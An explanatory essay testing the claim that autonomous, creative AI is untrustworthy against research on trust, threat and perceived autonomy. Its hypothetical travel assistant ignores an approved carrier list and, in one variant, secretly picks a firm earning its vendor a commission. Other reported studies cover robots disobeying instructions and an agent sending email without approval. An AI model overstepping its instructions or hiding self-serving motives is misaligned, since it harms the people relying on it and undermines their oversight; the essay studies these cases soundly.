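# Perceived Autonomy, Perceived Creativity and Judgements of Untrustworthiness

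## The claim and the terms it depends on

The autonomy-creativity principle holds that an artificial agent with both autonomy and creativity will tend to be untrustworthy "from the viewpoint of a rational, fully informed agent". An artificial agent here is any computer system that acts toward a goal, such as a robot or a software assistant. Autonomy means, roughly, that the agent sets its own goals and acts without outside control. Creativity, as psychologists use the word, means producing ideas that are new and useful.

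Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who build AI systems out of formal logic, proposed the principle in a 2018 book chapter. They call it PACU, for principle, autonomous, creative and untrustworthy. Most of the chapter develops a formal version, which they prove as a theorem. They say that something like the principle first looked plausible in the logical systems they use to model human thinking, and that they then wondered whether it also held of people. After some study, they concluded that it seems to be "flat-out true" of people, with a large amount of psychological data supporting it.

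The only psychological work they discuss in support is a popular book, *The (Honest) Truth About Dishonesty*, by the behavioural economist Dan Ariely. Ariely argues that most people cheat a little and then tell themselves a story in which the cheating was fine, and that creative people tell better stories. But he also writes that creative and less creative people differ mostly when the situation is ambiguous, in a passage from the book reprinted in The Marginalian's *Behavioral Economist Dan Ariely on the Relationship Between Creativity and Dishonesty* (2012). In an interview, Scientific American's *Unveiling the Real Evil Genius*, he said that a creative person in a military academy, with no flexibility in decisions, would be "perfectly honest".

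This evidence supports the claim less strongly than "flat-out true" suggests. Ariely studied how creative people behave, not whether others distrust them. Autonomy comes in only as looseness in the rules, which is different from an agent setting its own goals. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also use a different notion of creativity, which they call theory-of-mind creativity and define as acting in a way that surprises others, given what those others believe and expect. An agent can do this without telling a story or lying, and they acknowledge that Ariely's storytelling is not the kind of creativity central to their theorem.

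### Three claims in one

Read strictly, the principle is about what a rational observer ought to think. The evidence from Ariely is about what creative people do. And the remark that the principle is true of humans invites a further reading, about how people see one another. So there are three claims here:

- People judge autonomous or creative agents to be untrustworthy.
- Autonomous or creative agents are untrustworthy.
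- A rational observer ought to regard them as untrustworthy.

An example shows how these can differ. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to book twelve train seats to a conference in Lyon, using a list of approved carriers. The assistant could be a junior colleague or software with access to the company card. The assistant learns of a rail strike, ignores the list, and hires a minibus and driver for less than the train would have cost. Nobody expected a minibus, but everyone arrives on time.

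The manager may be rattled and resolve never to hand over the card again. If the assistant hired the minibus simply because it was the best way to get twelve people to Lyon, and would have asked first had there been time, the manager has misjudged a trustworthy assistant. Or the manager may be delighted and hand over the whole travel budget, unaware that the assistant is untrustworthy and chose that minibus firm because a cousin owns it (or, if the assistant is software, because its vendor earns a commission on the hire).

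What a rational observer ought to think depends on what the observer knows. A manager who has seen one unexplained departure from instructions can reasonably withhold trust until the explanation arrives, even if the assistant is entirely reliable. But the observer in the principle is an ideal one, which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu imagine as a perfectly rational agent that knows what every other agent believes, wants and intends. Such an observer would know about the cousin. Even so, its verdict need not match the facts about the assistant, and a well-meaning and competent assistant may fail, because the theorem defines an autonomous choice as one that even the ideal observer cannot compute in advance.

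The claims also need different evidence. Psychologists can ask people how they judge an improvising assistant, and can test whether creative people cheat by giving them a chance to. Neither result settles what a rational observer ought to conclude. That requires an argument about what the evidence warrants.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Much psychological work on trust starts from a definition that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, proposed for relations at work. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster. This willingness must hold whether or not the truster can monitor or control the other party, so a manager who approves each of an assistant's bookings before it goes through is hardly trusting the assistant.

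Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability, which matters for the principle because a creative agent is by definition hard to predict. Their example is a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. The boss is perfectly predictable, and for that reason nobody will risk bringing bad news. Predictability is therefore not enough for trust, but the example doesn't show whether trust can survive without it. In the Lyon case, the manager could not have predicted the minibus, but might well have predicted that the assistant would get everyone there somehow. Trust seems compatible with being unable to predict an agent's means, but not with being unable to predict its ends.

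In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to machines and distinguish terms that researchers often blur. Actual trustworthiness is how far an agent has the qualities that make trust in it warranted. Perceived trustworthiness is how far an observer judges it to have them. One can be high while the other is low, because people form impressions of character quickly and from slight cues, some of them irrelevant. In research on explainable AI, for example, Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether explanations raise people's trust, even though being able to inspect how a system reaches its outputs looks like a good reason to trust it. They call trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy its object is. Calibrated trust is about the closest concept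 in the psychological vocabulary to a standard for what a rational observer ought to do.

Trusting behaviour is what people do when they trust, such as following advice, delegating a task or sending money. Economists measure it with the trust game, in which one player sends some money to another, who then decides how much to return. Some researchers have used an AI as the second player, though Everett and colleagues point out that an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does.

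Judging an agent trustworthy, trusting it and acting on that trust are separate steps, and one often doesn't lead to the next, although the standard picture assumes that it does. People say they trust a system and then decline to use it, perhaps because the risks seem high or the technology is new. People also act on advice from sources they say they trust less. In one cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues describe, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their own judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Mayer and colleagues noted earlier that people cooperate with those they do not trust when they have no alternative, or when someone else will punish bad conduct. The Lyon manager might stop trusting the assistant but keep using it because nobody else is free to book travel, and someone who looked only at the bookings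 would wrongly conclude that the manager still trusted it.

In questionnaires, some researchers ask people directly whether they trust a system, others ask whether the system is reliable, and many combine the two kinds of question into one score. A finding that autonomy lowers trust can therefore mean several things, depending on what they asked.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. They argue that genuine trust requires a trustee capable of goodwill or of responding to a commitment, and that software is capable of neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people might nevertheless treat AI systems as things they can trust, and cite evidence that they do. Participants in one study found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say, but not "I trust the moon". The reply seems right about people's judgements, but the philosophers'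 objection also bears on the claim that autonomous and creative machines *are* untrustworthy. If no machine can be trustworthy in the full sense, then autonomy and creativity are not what disqualifies it. A machine with more autonomy might even come closer to being the kind of thing that could earn trust.

### Distrust and the absence of trust

A person can fail to trust an assistant without distrusting it. Distrust here means actively expecting an agent to let one down or do harm. A manager who has just met the assistant may have no expectations either way. If the manager later concludes that the assistant pads the bills, they will distrust it, take back the card and check every receipt.

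Researchers disagree about how trust and distrust relate. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) distinguish a model that treats them as opposite ends of one scale from a model that treats them as separate dimensions that can vary independently. They place Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's work under the one-scale model. Lumineau (2017), writing about business contracts, sees value in separating the two because a lack of trust does not necessarily signify distrust. Under the two-dimensional model, a manager can trust the assistant to find a way to Lyon and distrust the same assistant with money, which seems common.

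The dispute matters in practice because an experimenter who asks people only how much they trust an improvising assistant cannot tell whether a low score comes from people who expect harm or from people who have not made up their minds. The 2018 theorem does not separate these cases either. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu stipulate that one agent finds another untrustworthy whenever it does not trust the other to perform a given action toward a given goal. By that standard, an observer who expects no harm from the assistant but lacks grounds for confidence finds it untrustworthy, though most readers will take the word to mean something stronger.

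### What people base trust on

Mayer and colleagues also proposed an account of why people trust some parties more than others. They reviewed earlier lists, some with as many as ten factors, and settled on three qualities of the trustee. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get things done in a particular domain, so a person may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee seems to want to do good to the person trusting, apart from any wish to profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since someone can be consistently selfish. They also included a trait of the person trusting, a general propensity to trust others, which matters most before that person has any information about the trustee.

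In the minibus example, finding a cheaper way round the strike is evidence of the assistant's ability. Ignoring the approved list counts against its integrity if the manager regards the list as an agreement, but much less so if the manager regards it as a default. What the episode shows about its benevolence depends on why it acted as it did. A single act that is both autonomous and creative can therefore raise trust through one of these qualities and lower it through another, and the model does not predict which effect will be larger. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman say that a perceived lack of any one quality can undermine trust, but they do not specify how low each can fall before trust is lost.

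They also expected the balance to shift over time. They suggested that early in a relationship, people have little direct evidence about benevolence and rely more on integrity, which they can judge partly from what third parties tell them. These were propositions for others to test, but if they are correct, they matter for interpreting experiments. A participant who learns about an unfamiliar machine from a one-paragraph description is at the beginning of a relationship with it, so a broken instruction may count for more than it would after a year of good service.

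Research on AI often uses a coarser division between performance trust, which is trust that a system is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which is trust that it is ethical and sincere. Ability falls under performance trust, while benevolence and integrity fall largely under moral trust. A machine doesn't need to have motives for people to place moral trust in it, as long as they evaluate it as if it did. The two kinds of trust can differ greatly for the same system. For example, autonomous weapons could outperform human soldiers, yet Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust and disapprove of their use in military strikes, largely because people see the weapons as less moral. The importance of each kind of trust also varies by system. In a comparison of 20 AI systems that the review cites, perceived performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google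 Maps, and perceived morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones.

One widely used scale of trust in automation combines ratings of "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score. If that score fell after participants read about the minibus, the researchers could not tell whether the drop reflected doubts about the assistant's competence or its honesty.

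### How researchers measure these things

A correlation describes how closely two things vary together. The usual statistic, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is no straight-line relationship and 1 means the two rise together in an exact straight line. Ariely told Scientific American that students who scored higher on several measures of creativity cheated more on a maths test. This correlation doesn't establish the cause. Creativity may make cheating easier to excuse, or people who care little for rules may both think more freely and cheat more.

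A randomised experiment can separate such possibilities because the researcher assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ on average only in what the researcher did to them. Ariely also described an experiment of this kind, in which prompting some people to be more creative led them to cheat "a bit more". How well these particular results stand up doesn't affect the logic of the design.

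Even with random assignment, a researcher may change more than one thing at once. Suppose half the participants in a study read about an assistant who sticks to the list and half read about the assistant who hires the minibus. If the second group reports less trust, the cause might be the assistant's independence, the surprise, or the broken instruction. Distinguishing these causes requires further conditions, such as one in which the assistant has permission to improvise.

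A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. If independence lowers trust because it makes an assistant seem less benevolent, then perceived benevolence is the mediator. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months while their employer brought in a more acceptable appraisal system. Trust in top management rose, and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the link between employees' views of the new system and their trust. Evidence for a mediator is usually weaker than evidence for the effect itself. Even in a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns which assistant people read about but not how benevolent they find it, so some unmeasured attitude could be shaping both perceived benevolence and trust.

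An effect size expresses how large a difference or relationship is. For relationships, *r* itself serves. For a difference between two groups, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If people rate the obedient assistant 5.0 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the improvising one 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the people rating the obedient assistant would score it above the improviser's average. An effect of that size is large enough to notice, but the two sets of ratings still overlap a great deal.

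The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating a *d* of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as the corresponding values of *r*. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) recall in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* that Cohen conceded these values were somewhat arbitrary. The two sets are also not exactly equivalent. For two groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²), so an *r* of 0.3 converts to a *d* of about 0.63 rather than the 0.5 Cohen called medium. *General formulae for transforming Pearson’s r to the scale of Cohen’s d* therefore gives lower thresholds for *r*, 0.24 for a medium effect and 0.37 for a large one.

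Published effects may also be too large, because researchers can try several analyses and report the one that supports their hypothesis, and because journals prefer positive results. Preregistration is meant to limit the first problem by having researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis in a public, time-stamped record, normally before they collect data. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median *r* of 0.36 among 900 randomly drawn effects from ordinary publications and 0.16 among 93 effects from preregistered ones.

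That gap probably overstates the effect of preregistration. The ordinary studies dated back to the beginnings of the discipline, and only 20 per cent were experiments, against 47 per cent of the preregistered ones, so the two groups differed in much besides preregistration. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison in *Preregistration in practice*, pairing 193 preregistered studies with ordinary ones on related topics from the same year. They did not find smaller effects in the preregistered studies, but they did find larger samples and more frequent calculations of how many participants a study needed. This evidence justifies somewhat more confidence in preregistered results, but it does not justify reducing the effects reported elsewhere by a fixed amount. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*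 that preregistration cannot by itself correct a flawed choice of analysis. It also cannot correct an experimental design in which the improvising assistant differs from the obedient one in three ways at once.

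## Does perceived autonomy make people distrust a machine?

People who read about an autonomous machine become slightly more worried about AI in general. Their trust in that machine usually stays about the same, and it can rise if the machine acts on its own to help them. So the evidence that autonomy makes people uneasy is stronger than the evidence that it makes them distrustful. Much depends on what the machine does when it acts on its own, and few researchers have varied autonomy without changing something else.

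### What people mean by autonomy

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports three pilot studies with 374 US adults. In one, 124 people defined autonomy in their own words, describing independence, freedom, decision-making and control. In another, 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with autonomy. The core capacities were free will, self-control, not depending on others, and being able to choose one's own actions and revise one's goals. This everyday meaning is close to the one in the autonomy-creativity principle, but it doesn't include the theorem's further requirement that even an ideal observer cannot compute the agent's choice in advance.

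Sentience is the capacity to sense and feel. Participants associated it with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness, and ranked pain, pleasure and moods highly, but they also included free will. A description meant to make a robot seem independent may therefore also make it seem to have feelings, so a researcher who sees people recoil won't know whether they are reacting to its independence or its apparent feelings. The overlap is large. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an assistant as sentient, without mentioning autonomy, raised ratings of its autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations, while describing it as autonomous, without mentioning feelings, raised ratings of its sentience by 1.30.

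Autonomy also differs from automation. A thermostat turns the heating on without anyone touching it, but it has no goals of its own. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) defines AI autonomy as the degree to which AI can operate without human instructions or interference. *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) uses a definition from robotics under which a robot can be autonomous whether it creates its goal or someone gives it one. By that definition, a robot vacuum cleaner is fairly autonomous, even though it never decides to do anything except vacuum. Two experiments on "autonomy" can therefore involve very different machines.

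### Threat and suspicion

In the first of Pauketat and colleagues' main experiments, 254 participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. One group read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently of others. When a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, this Corion turns itself on, drops its maths calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. The other group read that Corion could never turn itself on. After the same breeze, it stays off until someone starts it for a new calculation.

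The descriptions worked as intended. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the autonomous Corion at 74.7 for autonomy on average, and the other Corion at 11.6. They also rated their agreement with three statements about the harmfulness of robots and AIs, such as that these may be harmful to future generations. Readers of the autonomous description agreed more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28). The difference is statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in twenty.

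A *d* of 0.28 is easier to grasp as a probability. Take one random reader of the autonomous description and one random reader of the other, and ask how likely it is that the first reports more threat. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the answer is

chance = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. Here *d* / √2 is 0.198, and Φ(0.198) is about 0.58. So the chance is 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the description made no difference. Expressed as a correlation, the effect is about 0.14, close to the median of 0.16 that Schäfer and Schwarz found among preregistered studies.

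That effect is modest for such an extreme contrast. Participants were in effect comparing a machine that cannot switch itself on with one that chooses what it reads, and their ratings of the two machines' autonomy differed by more than three standard deviations. Real products differ by much less.

Support for banning advanced AI did not change significantly, although Pauketat and colleagues had expected it to. Their questions were not well suited to detecting a change, because at least two of the three were about banning AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI. Someone could become more worried about autonomous machines, and even want them restricted, without answering those questions differently.

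The first experiment can't show that autonomy itself worried people, because the autonomous Corion also struck them as more sentient. Pauketat and colleagues therefore had participants in Experiment 3 (741 people) and Experiment 4 (1,451 people) read about a Corion with autonomy, sentience, both or neither. In both experiments, autonomy raised perceived harm and sentience did not. Since sentience did far more than autonomy to make Corion seem to have a mind, this is good evidence that people were not simply reacting to a machine with a mind.

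In the earlier Experiment 2, by contrast, the description covered only sentience, and participants rated the sentient Corion as more harmful (*d* = 0.32). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers who learned only that Corion had feelings assumed it was autonomous too, and that this assumption caused the higher harm ratings. Exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 fit this explanation, though they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

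The effect of autonomy on threat was also smaller in the larger experiments. Converting the published test statistics gives a *d* of about 0.24 in Experiment 3 and 0.11 in Experiment 4, which correspond to chances of 57 and 53 per cent. Weighting all three estimates by sample size gives about 0.16, or 55 per cent. Some of the drop may be chance, and some may come from the wording, because Experiment 4 removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the materials.

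Pauketat and colleagues also pooled the results of all four experiments and found an average *d* of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience. These figures average over seven outcomes, so they don't measure the effect on threat alone. Two of the outcomes were how autonomous and how sentient Corion seemed, which the descriptions were written to change. Overall, sentience changes people's reactions more than autonomy does, but threat is an exception.

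A remaining problem with all the experiments that varied autonomy is that the autonomous Corion acts without instructions and also abandons its calculations to read about the weather. Some readers may have been bothered by this neglect of its work, and might have felt differently about a Corion that turned itself on to finish the calculations early.

Zhao and colleagues studied belief in conspiracies involving AI. In their first study, they surveyed 300 people about how far AI in general could operate without any human help, and about ten conspiracy claims. The culprits were people in five of the claims (for example, that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly) and AI itself in the other five (for example, that it intentionally collects information to control humanity). The more autonomous people thought AI was, the more they believed the claims (*r* = 0.32),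 although the average participant leaned towards disagreeing with them.

Perceived intelligence showed almost no such link (*r* = 0.09), even though people who thought AI autonomous also tended to think it intelligent. So intelligence alone does not seem to arouse suspicion. People who saw a closer match between the interests of AI and those of its users, which Zhao and colleagues call interdependence, believed fewer conspiracy claims (*r* = −0.19).

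The link could also run the other way, if people who already suspect a plot see AI as more autonomous. Zhao and colleagues therefore varied both autonomy and interdependence in experiments, using a shopping scenario with 400 people and a banking scenario with another 400. They then repeated the shopping experiment with 400 people in the United States and 397 in China. Greater autonomy increased conspiracy beliefs, and so did lower interdependence. The four studies had 1,897 participants in total, and the two later experiments were preregistered. Varying interdependence separately was sensible because otherwise people might have read "autonomous" as "working for someone else".

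Both lines of work follow an older experiment. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as more of a threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

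This result looks stronger than Pauketat and colleagues' because it extends to opposition to research. But Złotowski and colleagues changed autonomy and obedience together, and a robot that can refuse an order to stop is alarming for reasons that don't apply to one that plans its own route. Their experiment shows that people feel threatened by robots that are both independent and able to disobey, but not whether independence alone has this effect.

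### Why threat is not the same as distrust

All these studies measured what people think of robots or AI as a whole. None asked participants whether they would rely on Corion or the robots in the video. Distrust is an expectation about a particular agent, whereas feeling threatened by AI means expecting the technology to have bad consequences for somebody.

People can feel threatened by a machine without distrusting it, and sometimes the same fact increases the threat and reduces the distrust. A travel clerk may see booking software as a threat to their job because it is reliable. Jobs are among the threats that Złotowski and colleagues measured. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, evidence of the software's ability raises trust in it, but the same evidence also raises the threat to the clerk.

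Threat and trust also differ in who is at risk. Trust is a willingness to make *oneself* vulnerable, and a person can fear for society while willingly letting an AI agent plan their week. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, worry about society consistently helped to explain the link between perceived autonomy and conspiracy beliefs, while worry about oneself did not.

Of these measures, belief in AI conspiracies comes closest to distrust, because it involves attributing bad intentions to somebody. But half of the claims blamed governments and companies, and people who agreed with those also tended to agree with the claims blaming AI (*r* = 0.78). Zhao and colleagues concluded that the two sets measured much the same thing and combined them. A high score might therefore reflect suspicion of the people who run AI systems, and it is little help in judging whether the same person distrusts the machine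 in front of them. Perceived autonomy was also almost unrelated to perceived match of interests in the survey (*r* = 0.04). If people took autonomy as a sign that AI was working against them, that correlation should have been negative.

General attitudes may still influence trust in a single system. Zhao and colleagues expect AI conspiracy beliefs to go with lower trust in AI, because conspiracy beliefs on other subjects go with lower trust in the supposed perpetrators. The little direct evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues measured people's attitudes to robots before they met Pepper, a humanoid robot. People with more negative attitudes found Pepper less warm and felt more discomfort. But the researchers report no significant correlation between these attitudes and ratings of how reliable, capable,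 ethical or sincere it was. With only 33 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

### Trust in a particular machine

Reviews of experiments that measured trust tend to find that autonomy increases it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a review of 24 studies of people working alongside autonomous agents, which found that higher agent autonomy increased trust. Fallahi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pools results from earlier studies, that found greater robot autonomy tends to increase trust. The finding came with a warning that unexpected behaviour by a highly autonomous robot can severely reduce trust.

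These results help balance the studies of threat, but a more autonomous teammate usually does more of the work and is often more capable, so people may be trusting it for its competence. The best way to isolate the effect of perceived autonomy is to keep a machine's behaviour identical and change only what people believe about who is in charge of it.

Fallahi and colleagues did nearly that. Participants visited a house, supposedly to check on it for a friend who was away, and met the Pepper robot there. It asked to see their ID, told them how to feed the friend's cat, and invited them to solve a Sudoku and to dance. The feeding task included a bottle labelled as diluted cleaning solution, so following the robot's advice about what to pour into the bowl seemed somewhat risky. The experimenters told 16 people that the robot was acting independently and 17 that a human operator was controlling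 it, though an operator actually controlled it for both groups.

People who believed the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere than the other group did, at 6.36 on average against 5.16. They also rated it slightly more capable, reliable and ethical, but those differences were not significant. The two groups' behaviour did not differ significantly either. For example, 13 of the 16 people with the "autonomous" robot showed it their ID, compared with 12 of the 17 with the "controlled" one.

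The sincerity result is fragile. With four ratings to test, there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one will look significant by luck, if the tests are independent, and this one would not be significant after the usual correction. Belief was also not the only difference between the conditions. In the remote-control condition, an operator came in before each task, adjusted the robot and announced that it was ready, which may have made it look controlled by others and in need of repair. People could also be expected to find a robot less sincere when they think someone in the next room is choosing its words. The experiment is evidence against autonomy causing a large drop in trust, but with 33 people it had a good chance of detecting only very large differences.

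Stapels and Eyssel had a larger sample, of 163 German students, who read about a home robot called VIVA. In one version, VIVA moves around and plays music on command. In the other, it moves independently, notices its owner come home and suggests music. Trust based on competence and reliability barely differed between the versions (3.52 against 3.56 on a seven-point scale). Trust based on benevolence was slightly, but not significantly, higher for the autonomous robot (2.89 against 2.65). Students liked the autonomous VIVA more but were no more willing to live with it.

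The descriptions in this study may have been too similar. People in a pilot study had clearly distinguished the two scenarios by autonomy (*d* = 1.09), but the difference fell to 0.26 in the main experiment. The autonomous VIVA is also extremely polite. It proposes a playlist and then waits for a yes, and few people would expect that to cause alarm. When the students listed their worries about having VIVA at home, they mentioned privacy and data security 143 times, and fears in the category that included the "danger of becoming autonomous" 22 times.

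### When a machine disobeys

Cases in which a machine ignores its instructions are more interesting for the autonomy-creativity principle. Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in four online experiments, reported in *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*. Participants played a game in which they picked a box for a robot avatar to collect, and each box earned points. Some robots could disobey and take a different box. One kind did so to get the participant a better result, and another did so with the same result. Participants then played a trust game with the robots, which measured trust through their behaviour.

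Both robots disobeyed, but participants generally trusted the one whose disobedience helped the score more than the one whose disobedience made no difference to it. The exception was when the helpful robot was supposed to prevent losses but did so unreliably. These experiments separate disobedience from its outcome, which Złotowski and colleagues' video did not.

That comparison alone can't show whether a disobedient robot earns less trust than an obedient one. The first two experiments also included a robot that always did as the player wanted and one that acted at random. *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Woźniak's summary of the research, says that people felt less in control as robots became more independent, but that trust "did not simply drop as autonomy increased". Trust depended on whether the robot used its independence to help or to act unpredictably. This fits the earlier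 distinction between being unable to predict an agent's means and being unable to predict its ends. When a robot picks a surprising box but reliably earns more points, the player can still predict the outcome they care about.

Autonomous machines can take control away from people, but Woźniak and colleagues found no general relationship between how much control people felt they had over a robot and how much they trusted it. *Supplementary Materials S3*, published with their paper, lists 14 correlations between the two, of which 12 are not significant. The other two, 0.46 in Experiment 1 and 0.36 in Experiment 4, both concern the robot that disobeyed without improving the result. Loss of control may therefore reduce trust when it brings no better result, but this is a guess from two of the 14 correlations, in experiments that, judging by the significance levels, had about 40 participants each.

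The same supplement reports that participants' trust in the helpful robot was almost unrelated to their trust in the same-outcome robot in Experiment 1 (a correlation of 0.07). In Experiment 2, the correlation was 0.30, just short of significance. If people mainly applied a general view of autonomous robots, those who trusted one of these robots should have tended to trust the other.

Ratings of how cooperative the helpful robot was fell into two clusters. Some people saw it as a partner, while others apparently saw it as something closer to a rival. An average can hide such a split. The Lyon manager who is delighted by the minibus and the one who takes the card away may both be common.

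### Acting without asking

Most AI agents that people now use carry out orders but take steps nobody approved along the way. Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, tested this with a chatbot that helps employees file business trip requests. One version submitted the request automatically once it had the details, while the other asked the user to confirm first. The paper gives the sample as 451 employed adults in the abstract and 462 in the analysis.

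The two versions received similar ratings for trust, which included items such as "I believe this chatbot will not act in a way that harms me". Hennekeuser and colleagues found a slight difference between the versions across their five measures taken together, but no single measure differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. One of the five, "perceived autonomy", refers to the *user's* sense of freedom, with items such as "I could control how the tasks were done". None of the scales measured how independent the chatbot seemed.

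The result suggests that leaving out a confirmation step does not by itself greatly reduce trust in a system. It provides little evidence about autonomy in the fuller sense, because both chatbots did exactly what the user had come for. Filing a form when it is complete is closer to automation, and the chatbot had no opportunity to take actions the user had not requested.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied a far more capable system, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages on the user's computer. Twenty computer science undergraduates used it for five tasks and rated their trust after each one on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest (3.10) when the agent had to draft and send an email to a professor, and this was also the task for which the students most wanted to be asked first (4.65 out of 5). They did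 not react the same way when the agent had to check which version of an assignment to submit, although a mistake there could hurt their grade. Pochampally and colleagues think the students reacted differently because nobody can unsend an email and somebody else will read it.

They also describe "delegation regret", in which students were unhappy when the agent acted without first showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result as successful. This looks more like a complaint about integrity, in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's sense, than doubt about ability, because the agent went beyond what the student had authorised. The same agent could be acceptable for planning a schedule but not for sending an email.

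Every student used the same agent, and the study didn't compare it with a less autonomous one, so it can't show that autonomy lowered trust. It shows only that trust in one autonomous agent varied with the task. The tasks also differed in several respects at once, and 20 computer science students are a narrow group. Still, the pattern suggests that asking whether people distrust autonomous machines is too coarse. These students seem to have been judging whether the agent was entitled to take a particular step.

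An experiment with a robot that coaches people on their well-being offers a rough test of whether the user's control matters more than the robot's initiative. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) gives average trust in four conditions, which varied the transparency of the robot's handling of information, the user's control, and whether the robot was proactive, meaning that it acted without waiting for a request:

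| Transparency | User control | Proactive robot | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | 4.81 |
| Low | Yes | No | 4.46 |
| High | No | No | 4.10 |
| Low | No | Yes | 3.96 |

The proactive robot received both the highest and the lowest trust ratings. Averaged across the rows, trust was about 0.6 points higher with user control than without it, and only about 0.1 points higher with a proactive robot than with a passive one. On these figures, people did not mind a robot taking the initiative as long as they could control it. But the researchers tested only four of the eight possible combinations of the three features, so the averages isolate each feature's effect only if the features do not interact. If transparency and control reinforced each other, for instance, that would appear in the averages as an effect of proactivity.

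A better experiment would describe the same assistant to every participant and independently vary three things: whether it follows instructions or chooses its own means, whether it has permission to choose, and whether the result is good. Woźniak and colleagues come closest because they controlled for outcomes, but their disobedient robots always acted independently by breaking an instruction, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

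### Trust in the maker

Autonomy can also change the basis of people's trust in a machine without changing how much they trust it on average. People often trust a new product because they trust the company that made it. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four randomised experiments on this transfer of trust. Trust in the maker carried over more strongly when the maker could steer the system, and less strongly when the user could steer it or when the system was autonomous.

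This finding means that autonomy weakens the link between trust in the maker and trust in the system, not that it lowers trust overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra point of trust in the maker normally adds 0.6 points of trust in the system, and that autonomy cuts this to 0.3. Someone who trusts the maker two points more than average would then trust an ordinary system 1.2 points more than the average person does, but an autonomous one only 0.6 points more. For someone who trusts the maker two points less than average, trust in the two systems would be 1.2 and 0.6 points below average. If autonomy changed nothing else, it would lower trust among the maker's admirers, raise it among the maker's critics and leave the average unchanged.

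So experimenters may find that autonomy reduces trust in an assistant if they test one from a well-liked company, and increases it if they test one from a disliked company. This may be because, as INSEAD Knowledge also suggests, people hold the designer responsible when a machine seems to have little agency, and the machine itself when it seems to have more.

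## Why seeing an agent as self-directed can raise or lower trust

The mixed results on autonomous machines are less puzzling if trust requires a trustee who has a choice. Many philosophers think it does, so they separate trust from reliance. In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", Annette Baier used the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he owed them nothing. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which is what makes betrayal possible.

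Trust may not be a matter of goodwill. Richard Holton objected that a con artist can rely on a victim's kindness without trusting the victim. In "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014), Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitments instead. On her view, we trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. If the Lyon manager doesn't rely on a colleague in accounts to book the train, that isn't distrust, because the colleague never agreed to book it.

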